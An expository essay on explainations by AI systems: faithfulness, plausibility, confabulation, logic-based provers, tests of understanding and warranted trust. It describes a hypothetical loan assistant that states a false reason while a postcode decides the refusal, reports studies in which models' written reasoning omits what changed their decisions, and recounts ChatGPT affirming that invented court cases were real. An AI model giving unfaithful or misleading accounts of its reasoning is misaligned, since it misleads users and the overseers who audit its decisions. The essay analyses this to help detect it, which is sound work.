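# How an AI System Can Explain Itself: Understanding, Faithfulness and Justified Trust

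## What an AI system's explanation is, and the ways it can mislead

An explanation of an AI system's answer is an account of why the system gave that answer. A doctor may want one before acting on a suggested diagnosis, and a bank may need one to defend a refusal. Explainable AI, the research field that tries to supply such accounts, is older than the systems now in use. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, applied rules that its makers had written by hand. It could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis, so its explanation was in effect a record of its own steps.

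Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have no such rules to print. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation to get the next. Each computation uses billions of numbers that the model acquired in training, and nobody can tell why the model gave an answer just by reading these numbers. If a user then asks why the model answered as it did, the model takes the original question, its answer and the new question as input and generates more text in the same way.

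### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a language model as a loan assistant, and it refuses an applicant. When the loan officer asks why, the assistant writes that the applicant's income is too low to cover the repayments, but the postcode on her form actually decided the outcome. The bank's engineers can discover this by testing counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the input, to see whether the decision changes. The assistant approves the loan when they change only the postcode, but still refuses it when they raise only her income.

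The sentence about income is a self-explanation: an account, written by the model itself, of why it gave an answer. A chain of thought is something else, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and then uses in producing that answer. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two orders as probabilities. Let $x$ be the loan application and $y$ the decision. With a self-explanation $z$ that follows the decision, the model produces

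$y \sim p(y \mid x)$, then $z \sim p(z \mid x, y)$,

where the sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". With a chain of thought $r$ that precedes the decision, it produces

$r \sim p(r \mid x)$, then $y \sim p(y \mid x, r)$.

The self-explanation comes too late to affect the decision. The chain of thought can affect it, and is therefore more likely to be a true account. But the application $x$ still appears beside $r$ in the last formula, so the postcode can influence the decision without going through the written steps. It can also influence the steps themselves, and the model may then describe the same income as worrying in one application and adequate in another.

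Something close to this happens in real models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models invented loan applications, among other tasks, in pairs that differed in a single attribute. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified them as members of a minority religion. In one pair, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the application it refused and a minor one in the application it approved. Where the decision changed within a pair, only 12.4 per cent of the responses cited religion as a reason. The effect is small, and the sentence made no difference for most applicants, but those whose outcome depended on it would seldom have learned this from the written reasoning.

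A third kind of explanation comes from outside the model. Some tools delete or mask parts of the input one at a time and measure how much the output changes. On the loan form, such a tool should flag the postcode. Another tool, LIME, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near a single input. These analyses are approximations and can be wrong, but they are based on measurements of the model and don't rely on its own explanations.

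*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that LIME and similar methods aim to represent part of a model's mechanism, whereas a self-explanation is an output like any other and reveals no more about the mechanism than the answer did. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies that this objection confuses explaining a decision with tracing the mechanism behind it. People can't observe their neurons when they explain a decision either, it argues, and both people and models explain at the level of content.

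The reply is fair, but it doesn't justify the loan assistant's explanation. "The postcode decided it" is also a statement about content. Any loan officer can understand it, and engineers can check it without examining the model's internals, but the assistant wrote something else. The hard line also goes too far. The internal values that a model computed while processing the form can still feed into the computation that produces the explanation, so an accurate report is possible in principle. Whether models use those values to report accurately is a question for experiments.

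### Four questions about one sentence

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what led the system to its answer. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The explanation "her income is too low" is not faithful, but the officer who reads it may still find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two properties and complained that many researchers conflated them.

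Justification is a separate question of whether the stated reason, as it applies to this woman, supports refusing her a loan. A low income does, but most people would not accept that a postcode does. The officer may just want to know how likely the refusal is to be right, meaning that the applicant would have failed to repay. A model can state how certain it is in words or as a number, which researchers call verbalized confidence. A stated confidence of 90 per cent can be trusted if about nine in ten of the answers given with that figure turn out to be right.

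Small changes to the story pull the first three properties apart.

| What decided the refusal | What the assistant writes | Faithful? | Convincing? | Good reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her postcode | Her income is too low (and it is) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her postcode | Her postcode counts against her | Yes | To few people | No |
| Her income, after the assistant took a monthly figure for a yearly one | Her income is too low | Yes | Until someone checks the form | No |
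| A weighted sum of forty items in her payment history | The forty items and their weights | Yes | No, nobody can follow it | Yes |

The assistant that openly cites the postcode gives a faithful report of bad reasoning. The report would embarrass the bank, but it is the most useful thing the assistant could write, because the officer can use it to justify overruling the decision and the engineers can see what to repair.

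The table doesn't show whether the refusal was right. Postcodes might predict default so well in this bank's records that an assistant relying on them is right in nine refusals out of ten. It could then accurately state 90 per cent confidence in each refusal and still give a false reason for it.

A false explanation is dangerous when it is convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasoning. In the loan case, the applicant finds a better-paid job, applies again and is refused again. An auditor who reads the files sees income cited in all of them and never thinks to check postcodes.

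People who read an explanation carefully can judge how convincing it is, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they could judge its faithfulness only if they already understood the model, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on.

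Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a perfectly faithful one. An incomplete explanation leaves out some real influences but may be correct in what it does say, so it should be distinguished from an unfaithful one. The explanation "her income is too low" was false, because raising the applicant's income changed nothing. It would have been incomplete if her income and postcode had both counted against her. An incomplete explanation can be nearly as bad for the applicant if it omits the part that would have let her complain.

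According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), language models tend to give plausible explanations because of how they are trained. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, and further training on people's ratings of their answers then pushes them towards human-like patterns of reasoning. The human writing includes many sensible reasons for refusing a loan, for example. Neither stage of training, as the paper describes it, checks a stated reason against the computation that produced the answer. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that people have long taken fluent explanation as a sign of understanding, but that sign may mislead them when the explanation comes from a language model.

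When a model explains its answer by naming a change to the input that would have altered it, a user can check the explanation by making that change and rerunning the model. If the assistant wrote that it would have approved the applicant on a higher income, a single rerun with the higher income would test that claim. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that the models of that time could produce faithful explanations of this kind, but that each explanation needed to be checked individually.

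### People give false reasons too

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best in quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation judge what would plausibly lead someone to prefer a pair of stockings, such as the knit or the weave, and report that rather than a memory of how they chose.

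Philosophers call the result confabulation. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes a person who confabulates as telling a story without the relevant evidence and sincerely believing it, which distinguishes confabulation from lying. She adds that "why did you choose this?" is ambiguous. Some people may hear it as a request to justify the choice, and give a good reason for it without considering what led them to make it. The loan officer's "why?" is ambiguous in the same way, so the assistant's text about income may answer the wrong question.

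The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their experiments do not show that people could never report accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the sceptics test whether people can identify the outside cause of a decision, when only the process of deciding is a proper object of introspection.

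Newer evidence also suggests that people can sometimes report accurately how they made a choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The stated weights were a good match for the weights inferred from their choices, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. The results differ from those of 1977 partly because the size of a home is an obvious reason to want it, while the position of a stocking on a table is not. But Nisbett and Wilson also predicted that onlookers would do as well as the people making the choices, and in these experiments informed onlookers did worse.

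That comparison gives a test for introspection, which means reporting one's own internal states by using those states rather than by guessing from outside evidence. To pass, the report must be more accurate than a well-informed stranger's, because the stranger might also guess correctly.

People can give false reasons without meaning to deceive, even when they understand what they are doing, so a false reason from the loan assistant doesn't prove that it is deceitful or that it understands nothing. But that doesn't make the reason any safer to act on. Bortolotti finds some value in human confabulation because it supports people's sense of themselves as competent and coherent agents, but a bank gains nothing of that kind from its software. One assistant may also handle every application the bank receives and repeat the same false reason in thousands of them. The bank can check the assistant's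 reasons by resubmitting the same application with only the postcode changed, which no employer can do with a loan officer, so a bank that doesn't run this check has a weaker excuse for a false reason than the shopper with the stockings.

### Kinds of evidence

As Sun points out, no one can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it, so researchers use several methods. They can use conceptual argument to work out what the loan assistant's explanation would have to contain to show understanding, and whether the officer needs an explanation at all before she can reasonably trust a refusal. Experimenters can plant an influence such as the postcode and check whether the explanation mentions it, which catches false and incomplete accounts. They can also test whether someone who has read the explanation predicts the assistant's decisions on other applications better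 than someone who hasn't.

Inspecting the model's internal computation gives evidence about whether the steps it describes took place. Training experiments test whether developers can make its reports more truthful. Comparing its stated confidence with its record of right and wrong answers shows whether it is right nine times in ten when it states 90 per cent confidence, regardless of how good its reasons are. Only experiments with people can show whether the officer, given the explanation and the confidence figure, accepts the right refusals and overturns the wrong ones. What she and the applicant get to see depends on what companies disclose and what the law makes them disclose, and the evidence on this comes from the record of systems in use.

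## What an explanation must contain to show understanding

Suppose the assistant has written that the applicant's income is too low, and the loan officer asks why that matters. The assistant replies that the repayments would take more than 40 per cent of it, and she then asks why 40 per cent is the limit. A human lender who understood the decision could answer several more questions like this, and would end with facts that need no further support, such as the figure on the form or the bank's record of which past loans went bad.

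Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, list 16 abilities that they would require of a general AI before anyone trusts it where errors could have serious consequences. The first is the ability to recount the reasoning behind any answer. Repeated "why" questions should lead to more basic knowledge until they reach first principles or given facts, and each fact and rule of thumb used should have a known source. Lenat and Marcus admit that people seldom hold one another to this standard, except in science and in important decisions about matters such as health and money.

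Many real questions have arguments on both sides, and a system should give both, along with its grounds for preferring one. Suppose the question is which language Fred speaks at home. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Fred's town speak Basque, the system should prefer the argument about the town because it is more specific. In the loan case, the officer would see that the applicant's ten years in one job had counted in her favour, and why they didn't outweigh her income.

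The system should also revise its conclusions when it learns something new. An assistant that has mistaken a monthly income for a yearly one should reverse the refusal once somebody corrects it. Lenat and Marcus suggest that, for critical uses, the system may have to go back to people and withdraw earlier answers. It also needs an accurate picture of what it does and doesn't know, so that it doesn't present a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported conclusion. It should be able to describe what would change its mind, and the officer could test this by resubmitting the form.

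In 2023 Lenat and Marcus judged that language models struggled with most of the 16 items on their list. For example, ChatGPT had written that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Developers have long since replaced the models they judged, but the list doesn't depend on that judgment.

A fluent enough model could fake much of what is on the list. It might give arguments for and against, cite the lending policy and express some doubt, even though the postcode had already determined the answer. But Lenat and Marcus first require the reasoning that actually produced the answer. That means the explanation must be faithful, a requirement that one kind of program meets automatically.

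### Programs that print their proofs

Lenat's own program, Cyc, is the result of four decades of writing down common sense by hand in formal logic. It holds tens of millions of statements, which took about 2,000 person-years to write. Lenat and Marcus illustrate how it reasons by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, and why.

The program has six rules: people love their children; a daughter is one of her parents' children; a first step is a significant accomplishment; anyone who sees an event knows who did what; learning that a loved one has accomplished something makes a person happy; and happy people smile. To prove that the person is smiling, the program assumes that the person is not smiling and then combines statements two at a time. It derives from the first two rules that people love their daughters, and then uses the description of the scene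 to derive that this person loves this girl. After about half a dozen more steps, it reaches a contradiction, so the assumption must be false. If a user asks why the person is smiling, the program prints the chain of steps.

The rules hold only by default. Some parents, for example, don't love their children. If each of the six held in 95 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 74 per cent. The chain is therefore a strong argument but not a mathematical proof, and a longer chain of such rules would be weaker. It is still a faithful explanation, because the program reached its answer by those steps.

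Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, accept the list but object that Cyc is proprietary and complicated, with more than 1,100 separate reasoning modules. They offer s(CASP), an open-source program that starts from a question and works backwards to the facts that would support an answer. In one of their examples, the rules are that birds fly unless they are exceptions and that penguins are exceptions. When a user asks whether Tweety the bird flies, s(CASP) finds that Tweety is a bird, finds no evidence that Tweety is a penguin, and answers yes. When the user asks whether Pengu the penguin flies, the query fails and the program prints a proof that Pengu does not fly. A refused applicant needs this second kind of explanation because she wants to know why the answer was no.

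Both papers describe systems that their authors helped to build. Readers can accept the claim about faithfulness without much outside evidence, because the proof is the computation. The claim about breadth is harder to check because, as Tudor and colleagues note, nobody outside Cyc's company can easily tell how much knowledge Cyc contains.

Both papers also propose joining a logical reasoner to a language model that would translate ordinary English into logic and the result back into English. The guarantee would then cover only the reasoning between the two translations. GPT-3, an early language model, once had to translate into Cyc's language a question about whether the listener had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular day. It produced a formula in which the date did the touching. A proof built on that formula would be a faithful record of reasoning about the wrong question. Newer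 models may translate better, but the proof still can't show that the translation into logic was correct.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN's printed rules were faithful too, but they left out the reasons behind them, which doctors and students needed. William Clancey tried to use the rules to teach medicine, and described the difficulty in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule was that young children should not get the antibiotic tetracycline. MYCIN could cite this rule but couldn't explain that the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and stains them permanently. Its makers had left the reason out because the program gave the right advice without it. But a doctor needs the reason to judge when to break the rule, such as when no other drug will save the child and stained teeth matter less.

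Another rule, for meningitis, checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism. MYCIN could report both of the rule's conditions. But the age check was there to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. A student reading the rule would probably mistake the check for medical knowledge.

Someone who asks a system "why?" may want its reasons for a conclusion or an explanation of what makes the conclusion true. Wei (2026) makes the same point about people in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*. Someone who asks how you know that the Earth orbits the Sun normally wants your evidence, while someone who asks why the Earth orbits the Sun wants the physics. MYCIN could give its reasons for its advice, but it could explain only up to a point why the advice was right.

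Wei works in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, and the notation helps to locate the gap. Write $t : p$ for "$t$ explains $p$" and $K$ for "the agent knows that". An agent who knows why $p$ is true has some explanation of it:

$\exists t \; K(t : p)$.

In Wei's earlier logic, on which the 2026 paper builds, an agent who understands why $p$ is true also has a second explanation, of why the first one explains $p$:

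$\exists t_1 \exists t_2 \; K(t_2 : (t_1 : p))$.

MYCIN contained a rule that young children should not get tetracycline, but it did not contain the chemistry of growing teeth that explains the rule.

A critic could ask for a $t_3$, and then a $t_4$. Lenat and Marcus stop at first principles, but few human experts could follow every question that far. Wei answers that understanding comes in degrees and that the standard depends on the setting. "The Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around" is enough from a child, but too little in an undergraduate seminar and far too little among astrophysicists. A loan officer would probably be satisfied once the answers reached the bank's record of repayments, and wouldn't expect a theory of why people with low incomes default.

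Language models have nearly the opposite problem from MYCIN. They can readily supply the chemistry behind their advice, but nothing in the way they produce an explanation guarantees that the chemistry influenced the advice.

### Understanding why as an ability

If a correct explanation can come from memory, giving one is poor evidence of understanding. Philosophers give the example of a child who hears from an adult that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child knows why the house burned down and can repeat the reason, but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

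In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills describes what the child lacks as a set of abilities. Let $q$ be the reason why $p$ is true. Someone who understands why $p$ is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can infer $p$ from $q$ and, given $p$, identify $q$ as the reason. They can also do both with a new but similar pair, $p'$ and $q'$. An electrician who understands why the house caught fire could see an overloaded socket in a barn and predict trouble, or see a scorched socket and work out what had gone wrong.

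Some philosophers think that the child only lacks further knowledge, such as how a current heats a wire, and would gain the abilities with it. This dispute matters little when testing a machine, because on either view the evidence would be how well the system handles new cases. For example, the loan officer could halve the amount that the applicant wants to borrow and ask for a new decision with its reason. If the assistant understood what it said about income and repayments, it would recognize that the repayments had become affordable. By Hills's list, a system that predicted defaults perfectly but could state no reasons would not understand why people default.

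In people these abilities usually develop together, but a language model can have one without the other. In the experiments in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), a model adjusted two kinds of software and stated each time what effect it expected. In the first task it chose settings to make programs run faster. Its choices helped in 72 per cent of cases, but its explanations matched the measurements in only 41 per cent. In one run it claimed that its change would make the processor wait less often for data from slower memory. The program ran at most 1.3 per cent faster, and the measure of those waits hardly changed.

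The pattern reversed in the second task, which was to tune the training of a neural network. The explanations matched the measurements in 90 per cent of cases, but the actions worked in 60 per cent. In one case, the model correctly identified the change that had made training unstable, then applied a fix that increased the network's error by 50 per cent.

The experiments cover only two tasks, so they can't show how common either pattern is. They count an explanation as right if the quantity it mentions moves as predicted, which can happen by chance. The paper allows for 10 to 15 percentage points of error in that measure, but the gaps are about 30 points, in opposite directions. These gaps suggest that neither a good explanation nor a good result is enough by itself to show that a language model understands what it is doing.

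### How many questions a procedure is worth

Hills doesn't say how many new cases a system must handle. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, do, by treating understanding as success in a very long examination. The examiner first fixes a scope, which is a set of questions $Q$ together with the probability of drawing each one. "Arithmetic" alone would be too vague, since nobody expects the same of a schoolchild and a professional mathematician. A scoring function $S$ then gives every answer a mark between 0 and 1, and an answer that gets 0 is ridiculous. A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

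$\mathbb{E}[S(q, \text{answer})] \geq PG$ and $P(S(q, \text{answer}) = 0) \leq RID$.

The first sets a minimum average mark, for instance 0.7. The second limits the probability of a ridiculous answer. "I don't know" also gets a mark, which should be almost nothing when the question is 1 + 1 and high when it is a major unsolved problem in mathematics.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham set the cap so that a system at the cap has a 95 per cent chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer. Solving $(1 - RID)^{100} = 0.95$ gives a cap of about 0.0005. They use 0.00052, or roughly one ridiculous answer in 1,900.

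No one can ask every question in a large scope, so the examiner draws some at random and works out what the results rule out. If the true rate of ridiculous answers is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ questions is $(1 - r)^n$. The upper bound on $r$, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

After 1,000 questions without a ridiculous answer, the bound is about 0.003, nearly six times the cap, so the system has not yet passed. After 10,000, the bound is about 0.0003, and the system passes. Solving for $n$ gives a minimum of about 5,800 questions. Even a few ridiculous answers would sharply increase the number needed.

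| Questions asked | Upper bound if none are ridiculous | Upper bound if three are ridiculous |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0094 |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 | 0.00094 |
| 100,000 | 0.000030 | 0.000094 |

Estimating the average mark is much cheaper than searching for ridiculous answers. A system that averages 0.9 over 1,000 questions almost certainly has a true average above 0.87. If a person has to judge each answer at 10 dollars, the search for ridiculous answers costs about 100,000 dollars, and the examiner must pay again for each new version of the model.

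The definition depends only on a system's answers, so an enormous table that listed a good reply to every question would pass. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept this kind of consequence because they hold that a concept has no meaning beyond its observable effects. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues instead that such a table would be too large to build. A table with one entry for every possible conversation of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, would need $10^{400}$ entries, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Any real system that passes in a wide scope must therefore use general methods for much of it.

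That is why an explanation can save the examiner so much work. If a system multiplies two numbers correctly and also states a correct general procedure for multiplication, it has in effect answered every multiplication question. Leyton-Brown and Shoham imagine a scope that is half multiplication and half literature. Once the system has stated the procedure, the examiner can ask all remaining questions about literature, where ridiculous answers affect only half of the total. The bound on literature alone can then be twice the cap, so about 2,900 questions without a ridiculous answer are enough instead of 5,800. If stated procedures covered nine tenths of the scope, fewer than 600 would be enough.

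To show understanding, an explanation must be an unambiguous procedure that also applies to other questions, such as a piece of code, an equation or a named table in which the system looked something up. Leyton-Brown and Shoham then assume that the system really used the procedure it states, and that it reliably applies that procedure to every question the procedure covers. They call the second assumption more optimistic.

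The first assumption amounts to faithfulness, and the saving disappears without it. Suppose the system recites the schoolbook method for multiplication but gets its answers in some other way, which produces a ridiculous answer once in every 100 multiplications. Its overall rate of ridiculous answers is then at least 0.005, almost ten times the cap. The examiner will never find out, because the recited method persuaded her to stop asking about multiplication. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse for her than no explanation, because without it she would have kept testing.

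She could protect herself by still spending some questions on multiplication, though she would save less. Or she could ask for the procedure as code and run it on an ordinary computer. The stated procedure would then be the one that produced the answer, which is also why Cyc's proofs are faithful. This works for arithmetic, but literature and lending decisions can seldom be reduced to code that everyone accepts.

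Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models did not understand any sizeable scope. They illustrated this with a ChatGPT session from November 2023 that asked which of two overlapping events started first, although the information given didn't settle it. ChatGPT chose one event, then switched to the other when the user objected, and each time its explanation mostly restated the premises. The session shows what an empty explanation looks like, but one hand-picked puzzle falls far short of the random sampling that their definition requires. The test would need several hundred questions before it could fail even a system that gives a ridiculous answer once in 100. Their conclusion is also limited to models of that period, although their definition applies to any model.

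### Right definitions, wrong uses

A definition of a haiku gives a way to tell haikus from other poems. Anyone who can state it should therefore be able to sort them, and an examiner who hears a correct definition would skip the sorting questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is safe to assume that a language model that can define a concept can also apply it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

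Mancoridis and colleagues start from the observation that people misunderstand concepts in relatively few ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake. Let $f$ be one interpretation of a concept, which sorts every relevant example into valid or invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly must hold $f^*$. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly but its $f$ still differs from $f^*$, in which case exams designed for people prove little about its understanding.

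*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* uses definitions as its initial test of understanding. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of their definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly by judging whether an example fitted, producing an example, or editing one so that it did or didn't fit. They failed 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They also misjudged about 27 per cent of the examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is no better than a coin toss. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't.

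A further experiment tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no stable idea of it. Each model wrote either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves in about three cases out of ten, while two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in 2 per cent or fewer. DeepSeek-R1 was consistent but often wrong, failing 52 per cent of the editing tasks.

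*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reader's critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize badly but objects that the experiment has no human baseline. This is the most serious gap. Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of failures that no person who understood the concept would commit, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. Many readers who can define a sonnet would write one badly. The critique also halves all three failure rates to undo the scaling, which makes the models look better than they were, because only the rate for judging examples needed halving.

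Some of the errors may also be matters of opinion. The psychological examples came from Reddit posts in which people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which biases each post displayed. A model that disagreed with them might have misunderstood the bias or just read the post differently. This objection is weaker for game theory, where a computer could check the models' examples.

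Asking for a definition may have been too easy a test, since a student can memorize the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a stricter one, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly. Success on later questions improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered all ten later questions correctly, which a model that was right 95 per cent of the time would do in only about 60 per cent of attempts.

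All seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The method still applies to newer models because it directly tests the second of Leyton-Brown and Shoham's assumptions. An examiner who assumed that these models could correctly answer every question their definitions covered would have been wrong about more than a quarter of the examples the models had to classify. Examiners can easily avoid this mistake by asking for the rule and then for several uses of it, including some that nobody would think to put in an exam for people.

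### What people leave out when they explain themselves

All these tests assume that a model's account of its own answer can be an explanation, which *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* denies. It argues that asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no special connection to what produced the answer.

The paper partly supports the reply that people don't report their neurons either. It grants that everyday explanations of human behaviour rarely mention such things and usually work well enough. A woman who says she took an umbrella because rain was forecast has explained what she did, provided she would have left it at home if the forecast had been dry. The loan assistant's sentence about income fails this test, because a different income would not have changed the result.

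Some explanations are useful whether or not they report how the model reached its answer. When a model writes a spreadsheet formula from a request in plain English, the user mainly needs to know what the formula does, and can check the explanation against the formula. A similar check would have helped the New York lawyers who submitted a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. Searching those databases would have exposed the error in minutes.

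The same advice would help the loan officer up to a point. If the assistant cites a clause of the bank's lending policy, she can check whether it exists and supports the refusal. She may find a sound reason for refusing the loan, but she still won't discover that the assistant refused it because of the postcode.

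## Whether justified trust requires an explanation

The loan officer could also ignore what the assistant writes and look at its record. Suppose the bank runs the assistant on last year's loans, and nine in ten of the borrowers it would have refused went on to default. She would have good reason to rely on its refusals without knowing how it reaches them. Researchers disagree about whether such a record is enough when the stakes are high, and the answer depends partly on what it means to trust a machine.

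### Trusting a system to do what?

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep some contract, a particular behaviour the user expects of it. "I trust the assistant" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify the contract. The officer may trust the assistant to predict defaults without trusting it to treat ethnic groups equally, and evidence about one contract may be of little use in judging the other.

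She must also have something to lose. She risks a borrower defaulting, and the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves. Someone who already knows the answer risks nothing by asking a machine, so Jacovi and colleagues hold that experiments which ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task don't measure trust. They looked at seven datasets commonly used to study explanations of language models. Only two or three involved both enough reading to make people depend on the model and enough harm from a wrong answer.

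Whether to trust a system to be right can depend on the type of case. Imagine a credit model that is right for 50% of applicants, no better than chance. It is right for 90% of salaried applicants but only 10% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. An officer who learns this can safely use the model for salaried applicants, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar case to show how an explanation can add to trust by helping the user tell right answers from wrong ones. But the officer could have learned the same thing from a record of the model's accuracy for each type of applicant.

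Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A company with a large budget may build both an accurate model and an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface has unwarranted trust, even if the model never fails her. To find out whether users' trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring it, making the model worse or better, and measuring it again. A larger change in trust indicates that more of it was warranted.

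Suppose the bank's engineers made the assistant refuse people at random but still write fluent paragraphs about income. An officer who trusted it because of its paragraphs would trust it as much as before, while one who trusted it because of its record would stop once she saw the defaults. An officer who relies on last year's audit won't notice a fault introduced this morning, but her trust is still warranted if a worse model would have failed the audit.

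Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of warranted trust. In their example, a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, or one with a long history of correct diagnoses. Trust based on how a system reasons, which they call intrinsic, requires the user to understand the system's true reasoning and find that it matches her idea of good reasoning. Even a faithful explanation may not achieve this. Someone who knows no medicine can follow every branch of a small decision tree for diagnosing a disease and still not know whether to believe it. The assistant's sentence about income fails for the opposite reason, since it matches the officer's idea of good lending but misreports the reasoning.

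Trust based on how a system behaves, called extrinsic trust, is trust in an evaluation. The officer has to believe that the loans in the bank's test resemble the ones she will handle, that the bank recorded their outcomes correctly, and that the score measures what she cares about. She may also take the word of an expert who has checked these things.

### The case for relying on a record

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In his example, if a reliable machine made today's good espresso, tomorrow's will probably be good too, and the drinker needn't know how the machine works. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies the theory to computer simulations, which involve far more steps than any person could check. If scientists had to check every step, they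 could never justifiably believe a simulation's results.

A good record is only one of Durán and Formanek's four grounds for calling a simulation reliable. Scientists can also check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements, compare it with simulations built on different assumptions, and draw on expert judgment. For example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, though one had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population falling ill. This agreement suggests that the predicted timing doesn't depend on the peculiarities of either program. Durán and Formanek add that scientists must also be able to justify these checks, and admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

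The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case for medicine. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts his argument that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody can yet explain why lithium steadies mood. Because medicine is a less complete science than structural engineering, he argues, it makes little sense to demand the kind of explanation engineers give from a diagnostic program. The history of surgery gives London some support. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the plausible theory that this would stop the disease returning, and only trials showed that the theory was wrong.

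*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, but calls London's point the best objection to its own view. But the comparison with drugs has a weakness. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, so evidence from one trial applies to other tablets, whereas a software company can replace the model behind a product overnight, and the old trial may then provide little evidence about the new model.

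Some writers have called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice", because using a less accurate system can lead to deaths. In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. Patients don't benefit from the more accurate system if clinicians don't use it.

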